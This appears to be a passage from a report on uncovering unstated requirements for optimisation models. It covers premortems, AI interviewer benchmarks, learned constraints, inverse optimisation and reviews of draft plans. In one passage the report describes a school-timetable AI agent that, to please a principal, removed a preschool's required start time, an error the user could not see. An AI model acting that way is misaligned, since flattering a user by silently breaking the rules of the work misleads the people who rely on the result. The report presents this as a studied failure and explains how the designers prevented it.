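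*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, published by EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, gives detailed instructions for running a premortem. A senior member of the team first explains the plan, including its early months of operation. The facilitator then asks everyone to imagine a failure so complete that former colleagues avoid eye contact in the street. For up to 20 minutes, people write down causes in silence, so that the loudest person does not set the direction. They then take turns reading out one cause at a time until none are left, before discussing remedies. EFCOG also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

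For an allocation system, the facilitator should describe a failure in which the optimiser reached its target score but the organisation still had to withdraw the allocation. Otherwise people may spend the meeting discussing late software and budget overruns.

EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. Each took about three hours and identified 32 risks on average, for a total of 1,232. Of the 425 risks that projects carried through to their risk registers, 313, or 74%, came from premortems. Later reviews, which examined the projects one activity at a time, found the other 26%. The 74% figure may overstate the share of all risks that premortems catch, because premortems came first and were credited with every risk that both methods would have found, and because the 425 don't include risks that both missed.

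The evidence is even weaker for a more famous claim, repeated by EFCOG, that imagining failure improves the identification of risks by up to 30%. In *The premortem*, Collins traces this claim to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons, although Klein's article described them as correct.

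The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment that Collins also describes. Gallop and Bischoff divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found more risks that were both creative and plausible in the premortem teams' lists. The premortem teams also found more of the rare, serious risks that the real project had missed. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests.

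Comparisons with other structured methods are less clear. Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, found that teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem, without spending longer on planning. Peabody also compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure in an experiment with 72 participants, but the premortem produced more in another with 82.

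Premortems may also lead people to focus on causes they cannot control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results or their own performance on tasks such as solving anagrams. The premortem made people less confident, but it also led them to blame bad luck and other outside causes, and it did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results. A team could usually have written down a requirement it omitted, so it seems sensible to ask each person for at least one cause within the team's control, though nobody has tested this.

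Even a good list of risks may not change the plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that named an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail. Excessive complexity was a main reason, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. To prevent this, someone should turn each accepted risk into a constraint, a term in the objective or an entry on the list of unresolved questions before the meeting ends.

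People are unlikely to uncover everything in a single meeting. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops held on the same day about the same clinic service for patients taking blood thinners. The two groups had the same facilitators and five people each, in matching jobs. One group asked "what if?" at each step of the clinic's work and found 61 risks in two hours. The other used a more formal analysis of how each step could fail and found 72 in six hours. Each group found less than half of the risks the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the risks identified in earlier staff interviews, incident investigations or discussions by the service's governance board.

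Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many risks the workshops missed. If 30 risks were on both lists, the estimated total is 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146, while the two lists together contain 103. A smaller overlap would imply a larger total. The estimate assumes that the workshops were independent and that every risk was equally easy to find. Some risks are much easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low, but methods that direct attention to different risks will overlap less, which makes it too high.

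### When a brief is complete

An interviewer, human or artificial, also needs a way to judge whether the answers are enough to build a model. Ge and colleagues define this precisely. Let P be the problem as stated so far, and let B(P) be the set of plausible ways to fill its gaps. For each way c, let φ(P, c) be the structure of the resulting model, meaning its decision variables, objective and constraints. The brief is complete if

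|{φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P)}| = 1

Some gaps in a problem description can be filled without asking, because every plausible way of filling them gives the same model structure. If a factory has 15,000 production hours available, for example, any modeller would treat that as an upper limit. But a demand for 1,000 units does require a question, because the factory might have to meet it at once or might be allowed to deliver some units late, and these rules lead to different models.

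The grain brief fails this test. "Buy 1,000 tonnes as cheaply as possible" could mean ordering 1,000 tonnes or making sure that 1,000 tonnes arrive, and the second reading requires a constraint on the risk of failure. The test does not detect missing numbers, because changing B's price from $205 to $215 does not change the structure.

The definition depends heavily on the word "plausible". If nobody involved has thought of a shared port, they will not consider one when filling the gaps in the brief, and they may pass it as complete. Someone could also keep imagining new conditions, so that no brief would ever pass. The test is good for finding ambiguities that a competent modeller would recognise, but it cannot show that a brief contains everything the principal wants.

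### OR-Clarify and InterOPT

Ge and colleagues built a benchmark called OR-Clarify to measure how well AI agents find unstated requirements. They started with complete optimisation problems, kept the numbers visible and hid about half of the facts that could change the model. The resulting 100 cases contain 178 hidden facts, 158 of which they labelled as core. An agent questions a simulated user for up to 20 turns, then declares that it is ready to model. It gets credit for a hidden fact only if it asked about that requirement specifically, so general questions such as "is there anything else I should know?" don't count.

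The best of the four language models tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, recovered all the core facts of a case in 58.3% of runs. With multiple-choice questions, the other three scored between 43% and 51%. The models also made unstated assumptions, such as assuming without checking that a courier returns to the depot.

InterOPT, a method from the same paper, looks for gaps and chooses questions in separate steps. At each turn, the model searches the brief and the conversation for missing requirements and adds up to three to a running list. It then drafts three questions, each tied to an open item on the list, and picks one, giving priority to gaps that could change the objective. The model decides when to stop and can do so while items remain open.

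With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT raised the share of runs in which DeepSeek V4 Pro recovered every core fact from 50.6% to 67.5%, but the number of questions per run also rose from about two to about ten. That is roughly 45 extra questions for each additional run that recovered every core fact, which is a small burden for a model that will place orders for years but probably too much for a single small purchase.

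In open dialogue, where the agent asks questions without offering answers to choose from, InterOPT recovered all the core facts in 53.8% of runs, compared with 58.3% for a method adapted from the interview stage of ORPilot, another system for building optimisation models. InterOPT asked only about five questions per run and, according to the evaluation, stopped too early in 40.6% of runs.

The multiple-choice tests also suggest that a requirements form works better if it lets people write their own answer when none of the suggested ones fits. In the standard version, the simulated user could reject all three suggested answers and write another, and needed to in 132 of the 1,129 choices that Ge and colleagues audited, or about one in nine. When the simulated user had to pick the closest answer instead, the share of runs that recovered every core fact fell from 50.6% to 44.7%.

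### Missing numbers and draft solutions

A description with the right structure can still lack numbers. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) asks the user for them. A language model translates the description into code, and SAILOR marks every number in the code that does not appear in the description. It changes each of these guesses and solves the problem again to measure how much the result changes. It then asks the user about a number that is both uncertain and influential, puts the answer into the code and repeats the process.

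On 1,723 problems from seven collections, SAILOR matched the correct objective value 27.0% to 87.6% of the time, depending on the collection, and asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions. When it kept the language model's guesses and asked nothing, the range was 5.6% to 34.2%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the answers rather than the order of the questions, because the average match rate across collections hardly changed when Sadeghi and colleagues stopped ranking questions by their effect on the result.

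SAILOR cannot repair a model with the wrong structure. When Sadeghi and colleagues used a weaker language model for the translation, the success rate on a set of industrial problems fell from 64.3% to 9.5%. A wrong structure can also make an important number look irrelevant. In the first grain model, the solver would buy everything from A whether C's price was $210 or $250. Once the buyer requires two suppliers that don't share a port, C's price affects the order. It therefore makes sense to settle the rules before spending people's time on the numbers.

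Some preferences emerge only when people see a proposal. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, studied this using a simplified version of San Francisco's school timetable, with ten schools and three possible start times. They blame the failure of Boston's timetable on stakeholders feeling excluded. An earlier project in San Francisco gave principals, parents and officials interactive spreadsheets to explore timetables themselves. The new study replaced the spreadsheets with an AI agent that proposes a timetable, receives objections and solves the problem again.

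Drossman and colleagues tested the agent on 436 simulated stakeholders. Each cared about one school's start time, how many students started at once and how much the timetable changed overall. The agent found the best timetable for the stakeholder in 65.1% of conversations, which lasted an average of six to seven turns. With a single exchange, it succeeded in 16.7%. Telling stakeholders to share everything at the start raised this only to 26.3%. Some stakeholders asked for a later start and mentioned crowding only after seeing a timetable that caused it.

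Ge and colleagues tried a version of this agent on OR-Clarify without its solver or draft timetables. This version recovered all the core facts in 48.9% of runs, hardly better than the 47.2% for a plain agent that asked open questions. The tasks differ, but the result suggests that much of the benefit in San Francisco came from the drafts rather than the style of conversation.

Conversation can also introduce errors that the user cannot notice. One version of the San Francisco agent, which wrote its own code, tried to please a principal by offering to leave some schools without a start time, "to illustrate just how tight things are". The principal agreed, and the agent removed the rule that a particular preschool must have a start time. Drossman and colleagues prevented this in their best version by limiting the agent to four operations: fixing or forbidding a school's start time, changing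 a weight, capping an objective and undoing a constraint. None of these can remove the basic rule that every school needs exactly one start time. However, an agent restricted in this way cannot add a kind of requirement that its designers did not foresee.

### When to stop asking

In principle, another question is worth asking if the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the cost of getting it. Suppose the grain buyer plans to split the order equally between A and B, pays in advance and would lose $500,000 more from an empty warehouse than from a half-full one. If A and B share the port, moving B's half to C costs $2,500 and replaces a 3.8% chance of receiving nothing with a 3.8% chance of receiving half. The expected net gain is 0.038 × $500,000 − $2,500, or $16,500. If the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that A and B share the port, asking is worth $1,650, which justifies a few telephone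 calls but not an expensive survey.

Nobody can do this calculation for a question they have not thought of. A practical rule is to keep trying new people or methods until one turns up nothing that would change the allocation. Asking the same people again is a weaker check, as the two clinic workshops show.

The person answering may also be satisfied too soon. In about a third of the San Francisco conversations, the simulated stakeholder stopped because it was satisfied or saw no way to improve the timetable, although a better one existed. An agent can also misjudge when to stop. Ge and colleagues added a reviewer that could reject the agent's decision to stop. In open dialogue, the reviewer raised the share of runs that recovered every core fact only from 47.2% to 49.4%, but it cut silent assumptions from 0.68 to 0.42 per run. An agent can avoid a silent assumption by listing an issue as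 unresolved, even if it never gets an answer, so a reviewer can be useful without helping the agent find many more facts.

Asking too many questions is also a problem, because people stop answering carefully. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that a small language model, told to ask when necessary, asked for clarification on 41% of clear queries and only 33% of ambiguous ones. After training that rewarded useful questions, a model of the same size asked for clarification on 26% of the clear queries and 87% of the ambiguous ones. The queries were about financial tables and were simpler than a purchasing brief, but the results suggest that models can learn to judge when to ask.

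### Simulated users who know every answer

All these tests of AI agents used simulated users, which let researchers run thousands of identical interviews. A simulated user already has the complete answer, whereas a real buyer may not know whether two suppliers share a port, may guess, or may give a price per tonne when the model needs a price per truckload.

The advantage is largest in SAILOR, where the simulated user answers whether a number is above or below some threshold and then reveals its exact value. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore warn that their question counts do not apply to people. They also chose which numbers to hide by measuring how strongly each affected the solution, which is close to how SAILOR decides what to ask about.

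The San Francisco stakeholders had a table of exactly how much they valued each feature of a timetable, and a tool that checked every proposal against it. Drossman and colleagues varied how much the tool revealed and how precisely the stakeholders spoke. Stakeholders got the best result in 76.1% of conversations when they spoke precisely and learned which of their wishes a timetable met, compared with 44.0% when they spoke vaguely and learned only whether the timetable was the best possible. Real parents have no such tool and may change their minds, so the success rate with people could be lower still.

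A simulated user who is too helpful can also undermine an agent's training. If the user reveals the goal in reply to a generic question, the agent can earn its reward without learning to ask good questions, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They therefore trained their agent with a strict user that gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. OR-Clarify's user also never volunteers a fact. Its results could therefore understate what an agent would achieve with people, since a warehouse manager asked about delivery dates may well mention the port without being asked about it.

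Strictness does not remove the main advantage, which is that every hidden fact has an answer. Ge and colleagues made the gaps in OR-Clarify by deleting sentences from complete problems, so somebody had already thought of each requirement and written it down. An agent that recovered all 178 facts would show that it can find requirements people know but forgot to mention. It might do much worse with requirements nobody has thought of, because even an honest, patient user can only answer "I don't know".

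## Learning constraints from data and past decisions

Someone who can't state a requirement can often recognise a plan that breaks it, as Anne Dantzig did with the bran. If people have rated enough plans, or left a record of the plans they chose, a program can search for a rule that fits. The search can only succeed if the requirement affected some of the recorded cases. The port that suppliers A and B share closes for 4% of orders, so there is a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) that two years of monthly orders include no closure. The delivery records would then contain no evidence of the risk.

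### Four methods

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint learning | Past plans with a measured outcome, such as a taste rating | A model that predicts the outcome, built into the optimisation | The optimiser picks plans for which the prediction is wrong |
| Inverse optimisation | Past decisions, and the known part of the problem behind them | An objective or constraints that would make those decisions the best ones | Many objectives and constraints fit equally well |
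| Constraint acquisition | A list of candidate rules, and a person's yes or no to example plans | The combination of rules that matches the answers | The true rule is not on the list, or an answer is wrong |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Demonstrated sequences of actions, and usually the reward | Limits that the demonstrator appears to respect | The program forbids whatever the demonstrator happened not to do |

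Constraint learning needs a measured outcome. The other three methods rely on what people chose or accepted, so they can pick up people's mistakes and prejudices along with their requirements.

### The World Food Programme basket

The World Food Programme, the United Nations agency for food aid, faces a version of Dantzig's problem. It needs cheap, nourishing rations that people will actually eat. An earlier planning model handled taste through "unwritten rules" that its designers worked out with nutrition experts. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, replaced those rules with a learned constraint, using Syria as the example. Leaving out the transport network, their model is

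minimise the cost of buying and moving the food

subject to Σ nₖᵢ xᵢ ≥ rₖ for each of 12 nutrients; salt = 5 g; sugar = 20 g; h(x) ≥ 0.5; xᵢ ≥ 0

Here xᵢ is the daily amount of the i-th of 25 foods, and h(x) is the predicted palatability of the whole basket, from 0 (inedible) to 1 (perfect). The modellers could write down everything except h, so they trained several kinds of predictive model to learn it from 121,589 baskets with known scores. One of these baskets, mostly wheat with some lentils and no meat, scored 0.436 and would fail the constraint. Another, with chickpeas, a little meat and some of the wheat as flour, scored 0.741.

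One of the predictive models was a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in a "leaf" with a predicted score. A very small tree might look like this:

- oil at most 18 g: 0.30
- oil above 18 g, pulses at most 40 g: 0.45
- oil above 18 g, pulses above 40 g: 0.70

A linear solver can't use a tree directly, but it can use the path to a leaf.

1. Discard every leaf that predicts less than 0.5. Only the third remains here.
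2. Write the path to the remaining leaf as linear conditions: oil ≥ 18 + ε and pulses ≥ 40 + ε, where ε is a tiny number that stands in for "above".
3. Add these conditions to the diet model and solve it.
4. If several leaves pass, solve the model once for each and keep the cheapest answer.

The modeller can also put all the leaves into one model. Each leaf j gets a variable lⱼ that is either 0 or 1, the lⱼ must add up to 1, and each condition a·x ≤ b on the path to leaf j becomes a·x ≤ b + M(1 − lⱼ). M is large enough that the condition restricts x only when lⱼ is 1. Similar reformulations exist for decision-tree forests and common neural networks.

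### The trust region

The small tree predicts 0.70 for any basket with enough oil and pulses, including one with half a litre of oil. Nobody would have rated such a basket, so the tree has no evidence about it, but an optimiser will choose it if oil is cheap enough. Maragno and colleagues therefore restrict the solver to a trust region, the set of plans for which they are willing to rely on the predictions. Every basket must be a weighted average of observed baskets x̂ᵢ:

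x = Σ λᵢx̂ᵢ, with Σ λᵢ = 1 and λᵢ ≥ 0

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. If no observed basket contains more than 40 g of oil, no average of the observed baskets does either.

To measure the effect, Maragno and colleagues solved the problem with 100 different sets of costs and compared the predicted palatability of each chosen basket with its true value. The figures are mean squared errors:

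| Predictive model | Baskets held back from training | Chosen baskets, no trust region | Chosen baskets, trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

The decision tree's typical error, after taking square roots, is 0.12 on ordinary baskets and 0.52 on baskets the optimiser chose freely. The limit is 0.5, so a basket predicted to be just acceptable could easily be inedible. The trust region cut the typical error to 0.24, still twice the error on ordinary baskets. It also raised the tree's average solving time from about 0.01 seconds to 7.5 seconds.

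If the data fall into two separate clusters, a single convex hull also covers the empty space between them, so Maragno and colleagues suggest using a separate hull for each cluster. They also tested a more cautious constraint, using 25 trees trained on different random samples. Requiring every tree, rather than half of them, to predict at least 0.5 raised true palatability by 11.3% and cost by 2.5%.

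The palatability scores came from a simulator. Its formula sets a target weight for each of five food groups and lowers the score as a basket moves away from those targets. The simulator made it possible to check the optimiser's choices against their true scores, which a survey of past baskets couldn't have done. But it also made learning easier than it would be with real people. The formula adds up the grams in each group, so replacing all the lentils with chickpeas leaves the score unchanged, and it assumes that every family has the same tastes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimisers exploit prediction errors and that a trust region helps, but it doesn't show what Syrian families like to eat.

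Learning one constraint doesn't protect against omitting another. Maragno and colleagues also designed chemotherapy regimens for advanced stomach cancer from the results of past trials, with learned limits on side effects. When they limited only the combined rate of serious side effects, 71% of the patient groups stayed within the limit for blood toxicity, compared with 81% under the treatments the groups had received. Setting a separate limit for each kind of side effect raised the 71% to 82% but shortened average survival from 12.5 months to 12.1. These figures are all predictions, because nobody has given the proposed regimens to patients.

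### A guarantee and its assumptions

A trust region reduces errors without saying how many remain. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, add a safety margin and choose its size from data. For a predicted number such as palatability, the method works as follows:

1. Train a model h to predict the outcome, and a second model u to predict the size of h's error.
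2. Keep N examples out of the training, and for each one compute the score |h(xᵢ) − yᵢ| / u(xᵢ), where yᵢ is the true outcome.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, and let q be the score that a fraction (1 − α)(1 + 1/N) of the examples don't exceed. With 200 examples and α = 10%, q is the 181st smallest score.
4. In the optimisation, replace h(x) ≥ 0.5 with h(x) − q·u(x) ≥ 0.5.

If q is 1.8, a basket with a predicted palatability of 0.62 and an expected error of 0.05 passes, because 0.62 − 1.8 × 0.05 = 0.53. The same basket fails if the expected error is 0.10, because 0.62 − 1.8 × 0.10 = 0.44.

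The theorem is that a plan satisfying the new constraint is truly acceptable with probability at least 1 − α. The first of its two main assumptions is exchangeability, which means roughly that the new plan comes from the same source as the held-back examples and could swap places with any of them. A plan that an optimiser picked for being cheap may not meet this assumption. If 95% of the baskets that pass are acceptable but the other 5% are the cheapest, the optimiser will choose an unacceptable one every time.

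The second assumption is that, once we know whether a plan is truly acceptable, learning that it passed the constraint doesn't change the chance that its interval, h(x) ± q·u(x), contains the true value. But if an unacceptable basket passes, its whole interval lies above 0.5 while its true value lies below, so the interval can't contain the true value. The proof requires intervals for such baskets to contain the true value at least 90% of the time. Both can hold only if no unacceptable basket ever passes, which is a stronger claim than the theorem's conclusion.

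A weaker claim holds without that assumption. If the analyst calibrates separately on acceptable and unacceptable examples, as the proof requires, at most about 10% of unacceptable plans drawn from the same source will pass. When unacceptable plans are common, they can still make up a large share of the plans that pass. If 900 of 1,000 candidate baskets are unacceptable, 90 of them may pass, and even if all 100 acceptable baskets pass too, nearly half of the passing baskets will be unacceptable.

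Ovalle and colleagues concede that the second assumption could fail and call it an unavoidable compromise. The method met its 90% target across 100 versions of a chemical reactor problem and 100 of the food basket problem, while a single predictive model missed it on both. The margin made the objective about 7% worse for the reactor and 1% worse for the basket. The basket test is the weaker of the two, because the "true" palatability was the output of another neural network. Ovalle and colleagues also describe the palatability scores as feedback from communities, although Maragno and colleagues had simulated them. If the predictive model is poor, the margin can grow so wide that no plan passes.

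### Working backwards from decisions

A purchasing department rarely has a rating for every past order, but it does have the orders. Inverse optimisation starts from decisions like these. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, describe the general form. Let θ stand for the unknown parts of the decision maker's problem, which may be in the objective, the constraints or both. For an observed decision x̂, the analyst looks for a θ in the set

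{θ : x̂ is a best solution of the problem with θ}

People are inconsistent, so often no θ makes every recorded decision optimal, and the analyst then minimises some measure of the misfit.

The planner's change from three machines and no motors to two of each could reflect a wrong objective or a missing constraint. If the analyst keeps the constraints and raises the value of a motor from 2, two of each is the best whole-number plan for any motor value from 2.5 to 5. Adding a rule that every machine needs a motor, with the objective unchanged, also produces two of each. If the first limit then loosens from 2x + 3y ≤ 10 to 2x + 3y ≤ 12, the best plan is still two of each with the rule, but it is four machines and no motors with any of the new motor values below 5.

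Most research has nevertheless focused on learning objectives. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) attributes this to the fact that learning constraints leads to nonconvex training problems, in which a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from an expert's sequences of actions, such as a driver's route. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The program finds the best behaviour under the constraints it has so far, compares this with the expert's, and forbids something it did that the expert avoided. It repeats these steps until the two match. Most of these methods assume that the reward is known, because otherwise too many combinations of reward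 and constraint would fit the expert's behaviour.

An early version, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Suppose a dispatcher can send log trucks by three routes with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and chooses each with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. The dispatcher then has a 24% chance of choosing the second route on each trip, and less than a one in a million chance of choosing it ten times in a row. Forbidding the best route raises the chance of ten in a row to 4%, and forbidding the worst route as well raises it to 100%.

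Likelihood alone therefore favours forbidding everything the dispatcher didn't do, which Liu and colleagues call a trivial solution. The usual remedy is to penalise each added constraint. In the truck example, the first prohibition makes the record over 50,000 times as likely and the second only 23 times, so a suitable penalty keeps the first and drops the second.

### Why no supplier got more than 40%

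Suppose another buyer has used the same four grain suppliers at the same prices for five years. Every month this buyer ordered 400 tonnes from A, 400 from B and 200 from C, and never gave any supplier more than 40%. A program that sees only the orders might infer a diversity requirement. Three explanations fit the record perfectly, and they give different advice when something changes:

| Explanation | Usual order | Order of 500 tonnes | Usual size, but C charges $225 |
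|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: no supplier gets more than 40% | 400 A, 400 B, 200 C | 200 A, 200 B, 100 C | 400 A, 400 B, 200 C |
| Capacity: no supplier can sell more than 400 tonnes | 400 A, 400 B, 200 C | 400 A, 100 B | 400 A, 400 B, 200 C |
| Price: each supplier adds $12 a tonne beyond 400 tonnes | 400 A, 400 B, 200 C | 400 A, 100 B | 600 A, 400 B |

A constraint is identifiable if enough data would single it out from the alternatives. Another five years of identical orders would not identify the constraint in this case. The analyst needs data from months in which the order size or a price changed, the suppliers' contracts, or a conversation with the purchasing manager. A learned rule can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because it gives the analyst a specific question to ask. "Why did no supplier ever get more than 40%?" is much easier to answer than "What are your requirements?"

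A buyer who mildly dislikes large orders, as if they cost an extra $12 a tonne, would place the same orders as one who pays the surcharge. Liu and colleagues make the same point with two routes worth 10 and 9. A traveller who always takes the second may be banned from the first, or may dislike it enough to subtract, say, 1.5 from its value. If the second route's value falls to 8, a banned traveller still takes it, but one who only dislikes the first route switches to it, because it is still worth 8.5 to them. A model that treats a preference as a ban is therefore too rigid, while the opposite mistake lets the optimiser break the ban whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

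A binding constraint also makes the objective harder to recover from behaviour, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves. Under a 40% policy, A gets 400 tonnes whether it is $10 or $50 cheaper than C, so the order reveals very little about how much the buyer cares about price. A rule that never binds can't be inferred from past orders, because it never changes them.

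None of the three explanations would reveal the shared port either. This buyer usually sends 800 of the 1,000 tonnes through it, and a program that learned to imitate the buyer would do the same.

### Records that contain only accepted plans

Organisations usually file the plans they carried out and discard the rejected drafts. Accepted plans identify some points in the feasible set but not its boundary. They fit any set that includes them, from one containing only those plans to one containing everything. A trust region is a cautious choice between these extremes, but it can be too restrictive. If a buyer has only ever ordered from A and B, every weighted average of past orders also uses only A and B, so the trust region rules out the suppliers that don't depend on the port.

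Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, learned constraints from rejected plans as well as accepted ones. Their example is radiotherapy for breast cancer, where written guidelines limit the doses but an oncologist decides whether each plan is acceptable. They point out that an analyst free to choose the constraints can make any plan optimal by fitting the constraints to it, so optimality alone is weak evidence that the constraints are right. Their method searches for constraints that allow every accepted plan, exclude every rejected one and make the best accepted plan optimal.

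In their tests, about 98% of the new plans that met the learned constraints were ones oncologists had accepted, whereas none of the accepted plans met all eight written guidelines. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi had five real plans, four accepted and one rejected. They made 20 copies of each, randomly changing the doses by up to 20%, and labeled every copy with the original's verdict. They then split the copies at random, so copies of the same plan were in both the training and test data. The method may only have learned to tell copies of one bad plan from copies of four good ones.

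The method also assumes that no rejected plan lies between accepted ones. Purchasing rules can violate this assumption. A buyer who will deal with at most two suppliers at a time might accept an even split between A and C, and another between B and D, but would reject the average of the two because it uses all four. A trust region based on a convex hull would allow that order.

### Asking for a yes or no

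When the files contain no rejected plans, a program can make up examples and ask a person to judge them, which is called constraint acquisition. Unlike the AI interviewers' questions, these never require the person to describe a rule. Suppose the program starts with three candidate rules for the grain purchase: no supplier gets more than half, the order uses at least two suppliers, and A and B together get no more than half.

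The program might first propose 700 tonnes from A and 300 from C, which breaks the first and third rules. If the buyer accepts this order, the program removes both rules from the list, and one more question about buying everything from A settles the second. If the buyer rejects it, the program can propose 500 tonnes each from A and B, which breaks only the third. It continues until every combination of rules that agrees with the answers would allow the same orders, which *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) calls convergence.

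If no combination of candidate rules agrees with the answers, the process has collapsed. Suppose the buyer has no objection to concentration but distrusts C, and so rejects 700 tonnes from A and 300 from C but accepts 700 from A and 300 from B. Both orders break the same two candidate rules, so nothing on the list can explain the different answers. Collapse is a warning that a requirement is missing from the list, but a missing requirement doesn't always cause collapse. *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) explains that a question is worth asking only if the example breaks at least one remaining candidate rule. No such question would reveal an objection that applies only to orders satisfying all the candidates.

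The number of questions is another limit. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) notes that it can grow exponentially if the person judges only complete plans, so newer methods also have the person judge parts of a plan, such as the amounts from A and B alone. Many methods assume that every answer is correct, so if a buyer accepted the first order by mistake, the method would delete two rules at once.

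### When past practice was wrong

A program that learns from past decisions can't distinguish a requirement from a bad habit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the recorded data inevitably miss factors the expert cared about. If a buyer ordered less from supplier B in winter because ice slowed the port, and the records include the month but not the port, the program may learn to avoid B in winter and would continue to do so after B moved to another port.

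Unfair past decisions are a more serious problem, because better records wouldn't correct them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the intent a program infers may not be ethical. Boston's old school start times favoured richer neighbourhoods. A program that treated them as expert decisions could have inferred that elementary schools in those neighbourhoods must start later, and then imposed this constraint on every new timetable. The rule would have scored well on a test of accuracy because it fitted the old timetable very well.

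Somebody therefore has to read each learned rule and decide whether the organisation would be willing to state it openly. This is a reason to prefer models that people can read, even if they are somewhat less accurate. The decision tree predicted palatability less accurately than the neural network, but a nutritionist can read a condition such as "pulses above 40 g" and delete it.

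## Finding gaps by examining the optimiser's draft allocations

Reviewing draft allocations can uncover requirements that interviews and past records missed. A grain buyer who never thought of writing "use more than one supplier" will probably notice when a draft gives one supplier the whole order. Some faults, however, show only when reviewers deliberately look for ways the plan could fail.

### Why people recognise more than they list

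Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how many of their own objectives people leave out when asked to list them. They asked business students to list everything that mattered in choosing an MBA programme, a choice the students had already made. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as location and the availability of electives. They ticked the relevant ones and marked those they had already written down.

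The 62 students who completed the exercise correctly had listed 7.4 objectives on average. They then ticked an average of 13.6, 7.6 of which they had not listed. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. Some students may have ticked items just because they looked reasonable, but this is less likely for objectives they ranked so highly.

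A later study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) identified two reasons people leave out objectives. They consider too narrow a range of objectives, and they don't think deeply enough to list every objective within that range. A checklist can help with both problems, but only for objectives its author thought of.

A draft allocation can reveal objectives that nobody thought to specify, and it also shows the size of the trade-offs. Drossman and colleagues point out that a transport coordinator may not know how much disruption to school timetables is tolerable until a draft shows the savings. The draft has to be readable. In their better designs, a script turned solver output such as x₃,₂ = 1 into "Everett MS: 8:40 AM".

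### The review, step by step

1. Solve the model as it stands, and show the result with names, amounts and dates.
2. Look at the extremes and the zeros. Mark the largest shares, every item at one of its limits and every item that gets nothing, and ask who would object to each.
3. Compare the draft with the last plan that people made. For each large difference, ask why the old plan was the way it was. The reason may be a rule the model lacks, an old habit or a saving that nobody had noticed.
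4. Generate alternatives that score almost as well. If the reviewers prefer one of them, ask what it has that the first draft lacks.
5. Remove one thing at a time, such as a supplier, a road or a key member of staff, and work out what is left.
6. Turn each accepted objection into a constraint or a term in the objective. If reviewers only edit the plan by hand, the fault will return the next time the program runs.
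7. Solve again and go back to step 2, because the new draft may have new faults. Stop when a round with a new reviewer or a new test changes nothing.

### Modelling to generate alternatives

The idea behind step 4 dates from 1979, when Brill argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that planners should stop expecting a model to find "the answer". Models leave out important parts of a planning problem, so the best plan may be one that the model ranks as inferior. Adding a few more objectives doesn't solve this, because planners then usually look only at the Pareto frontier, and an omitted element can make a plan behind the frontier the best one. Brill wanted planners to use optimisers to produce plans for people to examine and develop.

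Three years later, Brill, Chang and Hopkins described a way to do this in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, using a land-use problem as the example. They observed that a model often has many solutions with nearly the same score that would do drastically different things. Some of these may be much better on issues the model lacks. For a problem that minimises a cost f(x), their method works roughly as follows:

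1. Solve the original problem and call the lowest cost f*.
2. Choose a margin ε, and add the constraint f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f*. The plans that satisfy it are the near-optimal alternatives.
3. Drop the original objective. Instead, minimise the total amount given to the items that earlier plans used.
4. Add the new plan to the list and repeat step 3 until the plans stop changing much.

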